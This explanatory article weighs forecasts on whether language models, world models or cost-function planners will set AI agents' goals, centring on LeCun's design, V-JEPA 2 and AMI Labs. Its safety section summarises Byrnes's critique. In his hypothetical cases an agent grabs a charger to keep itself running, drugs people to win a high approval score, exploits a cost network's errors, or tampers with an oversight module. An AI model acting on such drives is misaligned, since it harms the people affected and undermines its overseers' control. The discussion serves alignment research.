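# Forecasts of whether language models will remain the executive core of AI agents

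## What it means for a component to set an agent's goals

An AI agent is a program that carries out an instruction over many steps, largely unsupervised. It may edit code, book travel or move a robot's arm. In 2026, a language model runs most agents. It interprets the request, breaks it into steps, checks the results and decides when the work is done. The component that does this job, called the executive core, turns an instruction into the goals that the rest of the agent pursues and decides when to change or end them. Some researchers and companies predict that another component will take over this job from the language model, though they disagree about which one.

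Robots show the alternatives most clearly, because engineers usually build them from several models with different jobs.

### One kitchen, three robots

Suppose a resident asks a household robot to tidy a kitchen where the milk has been left out. The word "tidy" doesn't specify most of the job, so somebody or something has to decide where the milk goes before the robot moves it. *Pixel* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a wheeled home robot, starts from a similar request about a bedroom. The robot might have to work out where objects belong, plan a sequence of actions and adapt when somebody moves the furniture.

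One way to build the robot is to put a language model in charge. A language model is a network that engineers train mainly to predict text, and then train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images or video, and answers in text. The robotics model Gemini Robotics ER 2 is an example. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and only text as output.

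Text moves no mugs, so the robot also needs a policy, the part of an agent that maps what it observes to its next action. Beneath a language model the policy is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which engineers make by training a VLM to output actions. It takes camera images, an instruction and the robot's own joint positions, and returns a short run of motor commands. A world-action model (WAM) can fill the same slot. It is a policy too, usually built on a video model, and it learns to predict future observations together with actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the two as

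$$\text{VLA: } \pi(A_t \mid o_t) \qquad\qquad \text{WAM: } p(O_{t+1:t+k}, A_t \mid o_t, \ell_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot has to go on at time $t$, $\ell_t$ is the instruction, $A_t$ is the next few actions and $O_{t+1:t+k}$ is the next $k$ camera frames or a compressed version of them. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, draw the line in the same place: a VLA goes straight to the actions without explicitly modelling the states that follow. In the kitchen, the VLM looks at the scene and writes "put the milk in the fridge", the VLA or WAM moves the arm, and the VLM looks again.

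A robot can also do the job without any words. The resident hands over a photograph of the kitchen as it should look. A world model, which predicts how a situation will change, usually given an action, estimates where each of many candidate movements would lead. A cost function scores those predicted outcomes, lower being better. The planner is the search procedure that looks for the actions with the lowest score. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), by a team from Meta and the Montreal institute Mila, applies this method to a robot arm at a table, with the cost

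$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1 .$$

An encoder network turns the current camera image into an array of numbers, $z_k$, and the goal image into another, $z_g$. $P$ is the world model's prediction of the scene after the $T$ actions $\hat a_{1:T}$, given $z_k$ and the position of the gripper, $s_k$. The cost is the distance between that prediction and $z_g$, which is the only part of the formula that specifies the goal. The planner samples many action sequences, keeps the best, and samples again around them. After several rounds, it sends only the first action to the arm, then plans again from the new image.

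The last robot was trained by reinforcement learning. Engineers wrote a reward function, such as one point for each item in the right cupboard and minus ten for a broken plate, and let a policy practise in simulation until its actions earned a high total. By the time the robot reaches the kitchen, the reward function is usually no longer part of the system, and the policy just turns camera images into movements.

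These labels overlap in practice. Engineers can train a VLA on reward, and they routinely train language models with reinforcement learning. The three robots differ in where the goal is located while they work.

### Four questions to ask of any agent

Goal-setting authority is the power to fix what an agent pursues. It comes in pieces, and different components can hold the pieces.

| | Language model directing a controller | Planner minimising a cost | Policy trained on reward |
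|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the overall goal come from? | The resident's request | The resident's photograph | The engineers who wrote the reward function |
| Which component turns it into a working objective? | The language model, in words | The encoder and the cost function | The reward function, during training |
| Which sets the subgoals? | The language model, one instruction at a time | None, unless the resident supplies more photographs | None explicitly; any intermediate steps are implicit in the policy |
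| Which decides that the task is finished or must stop? | The language model, a time limit or the resident | A step limit, a test for reaching the goal or the resident | A rule that the engineers set, or the resident |

No component invents the overall goal in any of the three. For the reward-trained robot, this is almost true by definition. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a set of notes based on Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats reward as computed outside the agent, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. The forecasts therefore concern the other three rows.

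In the second row, a photograph alone does not give the planner a usable objective, because the route to a tidy kitchen can pass through states that look worse. The robot has to open the dishwasher to load the mugs, for example, even though this makes the room look less like the picture. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) addresses the more general problem that plain distance to the goal can have many local minima, points where every small change increases the distance although the goal is still far away. It trains the encoder so that distance approximates a learned estimate of the effort the robot still needs to reach the goal. The person still chooses the goal, but training data now shape the objective that the planner minimises.

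Kadam and Parsa give a formula that makes the third row precise. Many robot systems split the policy in two:

$$g_t \sim \pi_{\text{high}}(\,\cdot \mid \ell_t, I_{0:t}), \qquad A_t \sim \pi_{\text{low}}(\,\cdot \mid g_t, I_t, q_t)$$

The high-level part, $\pi_{\text{high}}$, picks a subgoal, $g_t$, from the instruction, $\ell_t$, and all the camera images so far, $I_{0:t}$. The low-level part picks the actions from that subgoal, the current images, $I_t$, and the robot's sense of its own body, $q_t$. Only the high-level part receives the instruction, so whatever fills $\pi_{\text{high}}$ interprets a request such as "tidy the kitchen" for the low-level part. The subgoal can be a sentence, but Kadam and Parsa also list systems that use a path drawn on the image, a goal picture or a motion command. Much of the dispute about the executive core is over what will fill $\pi_{\text{high}}$, or whether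 a single network will do the work of both parts.

$\pi_{\text{high}}$ can take different forms. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) describes a household agent in which a high-level planner refines the goals and a low-level planner turns each one into a list of subgoals, such as searching likely places for a missing object. A critic watches the execution and can send a failed step back for replanning. In V-JEPA 2, people supplied the subgoals and the planner chose every movement. To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, the arm needed two intermediate goal pictures as well as the final one. A fixed schedule made the first picture the target for four time steps, the second for ten and the last for four.

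That schedule also determines when the agent stops, often by setting a fixed limit. The planner in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) keeps replanning until it reaches the goal or uses up a fixed budget of interactions. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to a model instead. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) describe an agent that uses success detection to choose between retrying a step and moving to the next. The authority to stop because something is wrong is separate, and it can belong to a model or to anyone who can reach the power switch. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that in Google's own tests, the newer model halted a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed once the area was clear.

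The powers to set subgoals, define success and end a task can be divided among different parts of a system. *PAIR* (Pyo, Kim et al., 2026) uses a simulated smart home with 40 household tasks, in which a small vision-language model (VLM), Qwen3-VL-8B, directs two different vision-language-action models. Every five seconds of simulated time, the VLM could issue a new subtask, continue the current one, wait or end the episode. In one version it could also operate appliances through software. The VLM therefore set the subgoals, but the benchmark fixed the conditions for success. The simulator also ended an episode when the robot met those conditions, fell over or used up an action budget of 1.2 times the average human demonstration.

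Neither VLA completed any of the 120 test episodes, with or without the VLM above it. Pyo and colleagues also tested the parts separately. When they supplied correct plans and software access to the appliances, more than 90% of the failed runs still stalled at moving around, grasping, or opening and closing a door, so the controllers alone were enough to make the robot fail. When they replaced the robot's body with a perfect one, the best planner they tried still completed only 57.3% of its plan on average. The separate tests showed that both levels were weak, which an overall failure rate could not have shown. That rate is also little evidence about which component should set the goals.

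### Why prediction alone sets no goals

A world model predicts the results of an agent's actions but does not by itself set the agent's goals. Most forecasts of a successor to the language model feature world models, often as if the world model itself would take charge. Suppose two robots have the same world model, but one planner is given a photograph of a tidy kitchen as its goal and the other a photograph of a wrecked one. Both robots predict the same result for any given movement, but one puts the plate away and the other drops it because their goal images differ. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) states that a world model is not by itself a policy or a controller, and needs a separate mechanism for planning, deciding or control before it can complete a task. Yann LeCun, the best-known advocate of world models, made the same separation in his 2022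 design, which gives executive control to a module called the configurator (Meta AI, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, 2022).

The exception depends on what the model takes as input. A world model in the strict sense takes an action and predicts its result. Some video models instead take an instruction and generate frames in which the task gets done. In the robots Zhang and colleagues describe, the video model generates pictures of the task under way, and a second network finds the actions that would bring about the scene in each picture. Those pictures are subgoals, and the video model chooses them. The meaning of a forecast that "world models" will run agents therefore depends on which kind of model the forecaster has in mind.

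Researchers still disagree about whether "world model" means understanding the world or predicting its future, according to Chatellier's *From language models to world models* (2026), an article for the French data protection authority. LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, uses the narrower sense, in which a world model lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. He also thinks the term is becoming a buzzword, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

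### Predictions, designs and sales

Three different things get reported as forecasts about agents. Some are explicit predictions, with or without a date. Kadam and Parsa compare VLAs with WAMs and judge, without giving a date, that the strongest systems will probably need both. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody could score it, and it doesn't specify which of the two would set the goals. A prediction about the executive core has to name a component and at least one of the powers in the table, and ideally a year.

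Other forecasts are inferred from a system's design. Google DeepMind's engineers put a VLM above a VLA, which implies that they think the arrangement works now but isn't clear evidence of what they expect in 2030. V-JEPA 2 steered its robot arm without a language model, but that is weak evidence that its developers expect future agents not to need one. The V-JEPA 2 paper says that language may be a more natural way to express goals outside the laboratory, and looks to later work that would join such world models to language models.

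The rest is investment and marketing. Chatellier quotes LeCun, whose new company aims for "the third revolution in AI", and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, co-founder of World Labs, who describes spatial intelligence as AI's next frontier. Hansen and Xu's launch post presents Gemini Robotics ER 2 as a high-level brain for robots. ABC News reports that Louis Castricato gave up his studies of language models at Brown University because he thought the fundamental research was basically over, and founded a world-model company, Overworld. It also reports that investors are committing trillions of dollars to language-model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Such investment shows that investors expect a return, which is compatible with almost any architecture. Overworld, for example, is building video game worlds and could succeed even if language models continue to set the goals of every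 agent in use.

Every company in this debate has a commercial interest in its own answer. AMI Labs and World Labs need world models to matter. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to language models, Physical Intelligence develops robot policies, and Nvidia supplies both robot models and the chips that run them. The reference works also have some commercial ties. One of the three co-authors of the tutorial by Zhang and colleagues is affiliated with LimX Dynamics, and Kadam works at Witsense AI. Remarks against the speaker's own interest therefore deserve extra weight. The V-JEPA 2 team's comment about language is an example, because the team was promoting a planner that runs without language.

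## LeCun and AMI Labs: goals written as cost functions

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent that takes its goals from a cost function instead of a language model. LeCun, then at Meta, called it a position paper, credited almost all of its ideas to other people and offered a way to combine them. No working system existed, and he expected that building one would probably take many years. Most later arguments about replacing language models with planners, including those about LeCun's company AMI Labs, start from this design.

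### The parts of the design

The agent has six modules. In a robot that tidies a kitchen, the perception module turns camera images into an estimate of the room's current state, keeping only what matters for the task, such as where the milk is. The world model predicts the results of actions and fills in what the cameras miss, such as the inside of a closed fridge. LeCun wants it to be a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that predicts an abstract summary of the future instead of its pixels, because most details of a future camera image are irrelevant and impossible to predict. The actor proposes actions and searches for better ones. A short-term memory holds past, present and predicted states and their costs.

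The cost module produces a single number, which LeCun calls energy and compares to discomfort. Engineers write one part of it, the intrinsic cost, and later training may not alter that part. LeCun suggests terms for overloaded joints, dangerous heat and a low battery, and others that would make a robot curious, draw it to human company or make human pain unpleasant to it. The other part, the trainable critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. It trains on past states stored in memory, adjusting its estimate for each one toward the intrinsic cost that followed some time later. A robot with a good critic could assign a high cost to an open fridge door without simulating the hours it takes for the food to spoil.

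The sixth module, the configurator, adjusts all the others for the task at hand. It does so for the cost module by changing the weights in this sum:

$$C(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i\,IC_i(s)+\sum_{j=1}^{l}v_j\,TC_j(s)$$

Here $s$ is a state of the kitchen, the $IC_i$ are the fixed intrinsic terms and the $TC_j$ are the terms the critic has learned. LeCun has the configurator set the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times.

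Reinforcement learning usually keeps the reward outside the agent, but LeCun puts it inside. An ordinary reinforcement learner can't access the reward function, so it has to try an action to see what reward it gets, and learning this way takes many trials. LeCun's agent can calculate the cost of a state that it has predicted but never visited, so it can reject a bad plan without carrying it out.

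### One planning cycle

LeCun calls deliberate planning Mode 2, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "System 2", or slow reasoning. A cycle begins when the perception module estimates the state of the kitchen. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as gripping the milk, carrying it to the fridge and letting go. The world model predicts the state after each action, and the cost module scores every predicted state. The actor then changes the sequence to lower the total cost, and repeats the process until it finds a plan with a low total. The robot carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the kitchen again and starts over. After each action, the memory stores the states and their costs for the critic to learn from.

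Some of the cost terms measure progress on the task. Others are guardrail objectives, fixed terms that penalise outcomes the designers forbid. With the terms sorted in this way, planning means finding

$$\check a_{0:T-1}=\arg\min_{a_{0:T-1}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[C_{\text{task}}(s_t)+\lambda\,C_{\text{guard}}(s_t)\Big],\qquad s_{t+1}=\mathrm{Pred}(s_t,a_t)$$

where $a_{0:T-1}$ is a sequence of $T$ actions, $\mathrm{Pred}$ is the world model and $\lambda$ is the weight on the guardrails. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) called such agents "objective-driven" and described both reasoning and planning as the minimisation of an energy.

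Control engineers have worked this way since the 1950s and call it model-predictive control, but in LeCun's version the agent learns the world model and part of the cost. V-JEPA 2 uses the same loop but finds plans by sampling. LeCun prefers to make every module differentiable so that the actor can calculate how a small change to each action would alter the total cost. This method can fail if the cost jumps abruptly from one action to the next, and the actor then has to use something like tree search.

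Mode 2 is slow, and because the agent has only one world model, it can plan for only one task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a Mode 1 for familiar tasks. The agent plans in Mode 2, then trains a policy to imitate the resulting actions. It can then use the policy to choose actions directly from the perceived state, without running the world model or computing the cost.

### Three plans for one kitchen

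Suppose the planner has found three ways to tidy the kitchen while a small child sits on the floor. The robot can carry everything in one load, passing close to the child, make several trips the long way round, or put the milk away and leave the rest. The task cost is low when the kitchen ends up tidy quickly, and the guardrail cost is 1 if the arm is likely to come too near a person.

| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total at guardrail weight 1 | Total at guardrail weight 0.1 |
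|---|---|---|---|---|
| One load, close to the child | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | **0.3** |
| Several trips, the long way round | 0.5 | 0 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| Only the milk | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The robot takes the longer route when the guardrail weight is 1 and passes close to the child when it is 0.1. It switches between the two plans at 0.3, where their total costs are equal. The world model's predictions are the same at either weight, so the robot's behaviour depends on who chose to penalise closeness to people and who set the weight of that penalty.

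Locking the guardrail weight would not be enough to prevent this. If the weight stays at 1 but the task costs are multiplied by four, the single load has a total cost of 1.8 and the long way round has a total cost of 2.0, so the robot passes the child again. To keep control, the designers would have to limit the task weights too, or reject every plan whose guardrail cost is above zero.

A wrong prediction by the world model can still lead to a bad result. If the model fails to predict that the arm will pass near the child, the risky plan gets a guardrail cost of 0, and the planner chooses it no matter how heavily the guardrail is weighted. This error is in the prediction and leaves the goal unchanged.

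Executive control in this design therefore lies with the configurator and with the engineers who write the fixed terms. LeCun's paper suggests that the configurator should change only the weights of the intrinsic cost terms, because more complex changes could make the agent's basic drives, including its safety guardrails, hard to control. However, this limit would not have prevented the outcome in the example, which required only a change of weight.

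### What the configurator would be

In LeCun's design, many of the other modules would be transformers, the type of network behind language models, and the configurator could redirect a transformer by feeding it a few extra inputs. LeCun argues that the agent needs a configurator because a single adjustable world model can share what it has learned across many tasks, while a separate model for each skill would need more data and computing power.

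The paper has much less on how the configurator would choose goals. LeCun describes setting subgoals as perhaps its most important function but leaves open how it could learn to break a complex task into manageable subgoals. In a list of the design's weak points, he calls the configurator the "most mysterious" module. The section on it describes inputs from the other modules but not how a person's request would reach it. If someone tells a robot to tidy the kitchen, for example, some component has to turn "tidy" into cost terms and weights.

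Planning at two levels could supply some of these cost functions. An upper planner would plan in long, abstract steps, such as getting the crockery off the counter, and each step would become a condition for a lower planner to satisfy. The lower planner's cost would measure how far the kitchen was from meeting that condition. The upper planner would choose these subgoals by minimising its own cost, which would still have to come from somewhere. In 2022, LeCun regarded hierarchical planning as a largely unsolved problem.

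A language model could turn the request into a cost function by choosing the terms and weights, and leave the choice of movements to the planner. LeCun's design doesn't rule this out, and the language model would then hold most of the goal-setting authority in an agent that otherwise worked as he proposed. LeCun wrote of language models in 2022 that "dynamically specifying a goal in such models is essentially impossible", but in 2026 people routinely give agents a new goal by typing it. His related complaint, that such models couldn't search for the best way to reach a goal, is weaker now that language models can work through alternatives in writing before they act.

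### Are such agents safe by design?

LeCun presents the cost function as a safety advantage. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in Paris in which LeCun, then still at Meta, called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", in contrast to language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. The contrast has some merit, because fine-tuning spreads a model's good behaviour across billions of parameters that nobody can read. In LeCun's design, the guardrails are in a known place, later training can't weaken them, and the planner applies them to every plan it considers.

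The advantage shrinks in Mode 1, when the agent acts from habit. The policy picks the action, and the cost module only records how good the current state is. Any caution has to come from what the policy learned by imitating earlier plans, so in an unfamiliar situation no guardrail checks the action before the agent takes it. For those actions, LeCun's agent resembles the robot trained on reward, whose goals are implicit in its policy.

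Steven Byrnes, who works full time on how to give AI systems safe motivations, raises a more basic problem. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he argues that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost, and that some of LeCun's own suggestions would make a capable agent harder to control. If the intrinsic cost penalises a low battery, the planner will favour plans that secure electricity. If the world model also predicts that people might not recharge the robot, the lowest-cost plan may be to get hold of a charger without asking. Byrnes makes the same case about the terms for pain and curiosity. These are examples of instrumental convergence, in which almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep itself running and to gather power and resources.

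The engineers could delete those three terms. Byrnes replies that the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and that useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentives. LeCun has argued elsewhere that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and that intelligence doesn't produce such a drive. That may be true, but in Byrnes's argument the drives come from the cost terms, and intelligence only makes the agent better at satisfying them.

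LeCun's remedy is to add social terms, which the paper describes only in a few phrases about finding human company rewarding and human pain unpleasant. Byrnes works out how engineers might build them. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is feeling joy or is in pain. Engineers would train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze it and make it part of the intrinsic cost. Byrnes then imagines an agent that straps people into beds and drips heroin into them until they deliriously praise it. The network might give this scene a nearly perfect score. Byrnes argues that the proposal gives no strong reason to think an agent wouldn't do this, without claiming that one certainly would.

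The example is extreme, but it rests on a common weakness of neural networks, which often misjudge inputs unlike their training data. This design depends on two networks, the frozen one and the critic, to judge unfamiliar situations correctly. Planning makes the weakness worse, because a planner that searches a huge range of plans for the lowest score will tend to find ones that a network has mistakenly scored too low. Byrnes sees some promise in penalizing unfamiliar plans, but warns that the obvious versions of such a penalty would cripple the agent's ability to learn or invent.

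A commenter pointed out that LeCun's cost module would take as input the world model's abstract summary of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might ease one of the two problems but saw new ones. People would have to label arrays of numbers whose meaning is obscure. The meaning of those numbers can also shift as the world model keeps learning, while the intrinsic cost computed from them must stay the same. A term that once detected a frightened child might come to detect something else. This seems the hardest objection for LeCun to answer, because it applies to a modest household robot as much as to a superhuman planner. Another commenter suggested letting the world model change very slowly, so that the other parts and the people overseeing them could keep up, but such a robot would also be slow to adapt.

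*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes from May 2023, proposes an extra module called the Altruism Controller. It would track how much the social and self-serving terms usually contribute to the agent's plans in each kind of situation. For instance, saving battery power might normally dominate the plan for an arm movement, while people's happiness dominates the plan for a day. If self-serving terms suddenly dominated the plan for a day, the controller would make the agent plan again or reconfigure itself. The reply concedes that this module could fail too, or the robot could tamper with it. A commenter objected that the description gave no idea of what code to write.

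Byrnes acknowledges that he had to guess at what LeCun meant. A better intrinsic cost may well exist, since most people manage to be kind with the drives they have. Byrnes also grants part of LeCun's case, writing in the comments that it matters for safety research to know which part of a system holds the world model and which holds the values. But a guardrail is only as good as the formula that expresses it, and so far there has been little to test. V-JEPA 2's cost function, for example, has no guardrail term.

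### LeCun's predictions, 2025 to 2026

LeCun made his clearest forecast about the executive core at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. He said the current generation of language models would last another three to five years, and predicted that by January 2030 nobody sensible would use them as the central component of an AI system. They could still survive in a lesser role under this forecast. LeCun was still chief AI scientist at Meta, which was developing its own language models, so the prediction went against his employer's interest.

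Since founding AMI Labs, LeCun has more often made a different claim, that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. In March 2026 he called the idea that they will "complete nonsense", according to LLMBase, a website that summarised a Wired article. Brown University (2026) reported a lecture in which he said that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars invested was counting on that idea, which he called "complete BS". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that in July he explained to the RAISE conference why he considered language models a dead end.

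Even if LeCun is right that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, they could still run agents, because they may be the best components available for turning a request into subgoals.

LeCun's 2022 paper argues that language models handle discrete symbols, which suits text but not continuous signals such as video, and that learning from text alone gives them only a shallow grasp of the physical world. LeCun has also argued that their errors compound over long outputs. The argument about video is a good reason not to use text to plan the path of a robot's arm, but a weaker reason not to let a language model choose "put the milk in the fridge" as the next subgoal, since that step is already expressed in words.

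AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has taken a milder position than LeCun did in Davos. According to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, LeBrun told TechCrunch in July 2026 that world models would complement language models rather than replace them. He may have had customers in mind, since many of them already use language models. His remark is consistent with two arrangements. A language model could translate requests for a planner that makes the decisions, or it could make the decisions itself and call the planner as a tool. Only the first would help LeCun's prediction come true.

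### AMI Labs

LeCun incorporated AMI Labs in Paris in December 2025, a month after leaving Meta. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune on 19 December that the company was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $3.5 billion. It raised $1.03 billion at that valuation, excluding the new money, in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office.

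The company's stated purpose on its website is to "build intelligent systems that understand the real world", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Who's behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's 'world model' startup*. A company statement reproduced by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, is closer to the 2022 paper. It describes systems that predict the consequences of actions so that they can plan under real-world constraints, "with an emphasis on safety and reliability". That description includes prediction and planning but not the source of the goals. LLMBase lists manufacturers, biomedical companies and robotics companies as intended customers, and Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* mentions drones and robotaxis as possible uses.

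AMI Labs has published little that an outsider could test. FutureSearch, which makes forecasts about AI companies, found that by early August 2026 AMI had produced theoretical papers on JEPA but no downloadable model or demonstration. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) took some of the preprints that LeCun's circle posted in late May as a sign that current models of this kind remain brittle. AMI has an exclusive partnership with Nabla, which plans to build healthcare agents on AMI's world models. Those agents may eventually show which component AMI's partners put in charge, though an exclusive deal wouldn't make the underlying model public.

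In September, Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, told a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase" and wasn't discussing products in public. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, attributes such caution across the industry to fear of attracting competitors. Even Physicl, which supplies data to world-model developers, mostly doesn't know what they will use it for. Begeek's *World models* (2026) also describes the silence as strategic. It may well be, but it prevents anyone outside AMI from checking whether its engineers have solved the configurator problem, or are even still working on a configurator.

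LeCun's timetable has varied. FutureSearch cites a remark to Wired that AMI would release its first models "quickly" and an indication that there might be no product for around five years. It also cites a July 2026 BBC interview in which LeCun said he planned to refine the model until the end of the year and hoped for industrial uses in 2027. FutureSearch's median forecast for AMI's first public product, model or programming interface is May 2028, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to January 2031. It gives AMI a 15% chance of beating the leading language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028. The forecaster admits to believing in language models, which may have biased these forecasts against AMI.

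A benchmark win would probably come in an area such as video planning or physical reasoning, where FutureSearch considers language models weak. It would show that AMI's model predicts the physical world better, which would help an agent regardless of which component sets its goals. LeCun's Davos prediction requires a larger change. If AMI's first release arrives in May 2028, developers would have about 20 months to build agents around it before the prediction's deadline. Another company's planner could also make the prediction come true.

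## Robots that plan with learned predictions: tests of LeCun's approach

Researchers have built and tested part of LeCun's design, a JEPA world model paired with a planner that searches for actions. In the best-known tests, a robot arm picked up and placed objects in laboratories that its training data didn't include, but the experimenters gave it a picture of every goal. In 2026, newer planners began to produce their own intermediate goals, though people still supplied the final goal.

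### How a JEPA learns

A JEPA consists of an encoder, which turns an image or video into an array of numbers called an embedding, and a predictor, which estimates the embedding of something hidden from it. For *V-JEPA 2*, Meta's team hid patches of internet videos and trained both networks to fill in the embeddings of the missing patches. The training objective was

$$\min_{\theta,\phi,\Delta_y}\;\lVert P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y))\rVert_1$$

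where $x$ is the video with patches missing, $y$ is the full video, $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor and $\Delta_y$ marks the places to fill in.

The two networks could minimise this error without learning anything. If the encoder gave every video the same embedding, which researchers call collapse, the predictor would always be right, but the embedding would contain no information. Collapse would also make the planner useless, because every predicted outcome would be at distance zero from the goal and so would score the same.

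V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by computing its targets with a separate copy of the encoder, $E_{\bar\theta}$, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the main encoder's. The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, prevents training from adjusting the targets directly to make them easier to predict. This works in practice but does not specify how the embeddings should be distributed. LeJEPA, which LeCun and Randall Balestriero of Brown University introduced in November 2025, adds a penalty called SIGReg that pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread in every direction. The penalty rules out collapse because a collapsed encoder's output is constant and so has no spread.

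*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) writes the objective for a robot's world model as

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P(E(o_k),g(a_k))-E(o_{k+1})\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(E)$$

where $o_k$ is the current observation, $g(a_k)$ is an encoding of the robot's action and $\mathcal{R}$ is the SIGReg penalty. A planner needs this version, which takes the action into account.

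### Planning by search

The V-JEPA 2 team added actions in a second stage of training. They first trained the encoder on more than a million hours of video, then froze it and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot arm footage from the public Droid dataset. The footage had no labels for the task or for whether the attempt succeeded. Each action was seven numbers describing how the gripper's position, orientation and opening changed between frames.

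The planner searches for actions using V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions. It draws its first candidates from bell curves centred on zero, then shifts and narrows the curves around the candidates predicted to end closest to the goal picture. After ten rounds, the arm carries out the average action from the final curves.

The planner tested 800 candidates per round and made 8,000 predictions in total for a movement of at most about 13 centimetres. In the team's timing test, it planned only one action ahead. The team compared its reaching behaviour to visual servoing, an older technique in which a robot uses camera feedback to home in on a target. That comparison seems fair, so these tests involved little planning in the everyday sense of working out a route.

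### V-JEPA 2 on robot arms

The team tested the system on Franka arms in two laboratories, without collecting any training data there. Each arm had a single low-resolution camera. The comparison systems were Octo, a vision-language-action model from 2024 that can take a goal picture, and Nvidia's Cosmos, which predicts future video frames instead of embeddings. The team fine-tuned both on Droid. In the second laboratory, where all three systems ran, they had these success rates over ten trials per task:

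| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 10% | 0% |

Across both laboratories, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of pick-and-place trials with the cup and 65% with the box. Ten trials are too few to distinguish a 60% success rate from an 80% one, so chance may explain why the arm appears better at moving a cup than at grasping one. The intermediate goal images in the pick-and-place task may also have helped. V-JEPA 2-AC's lead over Octo at pick-and-place is too large to be explained by chance.

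The comparison with Cosmos is harder to interpret because its low scores could reflect a smaller search as well as worse predictions. The team gave Cosmos only 80 candidates per round, and it still took four minutes to choose each action on one graphics card, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC. At 18 actions, a pick-and-place attempt would take over an hour with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC. Predicting embeddings clearly takes less computation than generating video.

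Camera position was a serious weakness because the robot's base was often out of view, so the model had to infer from the image which direction a command would move the gripper. The team tried camera positions by hand until one worked for every experiment. Planning further ahead was also difficult, because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

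The experimenters supplied every goal picture, and neither comparison system used a language model to choose its subgoals. The results are therefore evidence about prediction and control, but they don't show which component should direct the agent.

### What the encoder recovers

A planner that measures distance between embeddings depends on those distances corresponding to real ones. If the encoder mixes up a cup's position with its colour, a plan that is short in the embedding space may be long in the room. In May 2026, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that this doesn't happen under certain conditions.

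Their proof concerns a world described by hidden variables $z$, such as the angles of a robot's joints, which a camera turns into images in some unknown way. The variables are independent and Gaussian, and each state leads to the next by

$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is random noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the old state persists. LeJEPA trains the encoder to give neighbouring states similar embeddings while keeping the embeddings Gaussian. For an output $h_i$ with a spread of one, the correlation between neighbouring states is

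$$\mathbb{E}[h_i(z')h_i(z)]=w_1\rho+w_2\rho^2+w_3\rho^3+\dots\le\rho$$

where $w_1$ is the share of the output that is linear in the hidden variables, $w_2$ the quadratic share, and so on. If $\rho$ is 0.9, a purely linear output has a correlation of 0.9, a quadratic one 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73. Any distortion therefore increases the training error, and the best possible encoder recovers the true variables, except that it may rotate them as a set. A second theorem shows that, within a broader class of worlds with independent variables and additive noise, only Gaussian variables have this guarantee. The team checked the proofs by computer, taking some standard lemmas as given.

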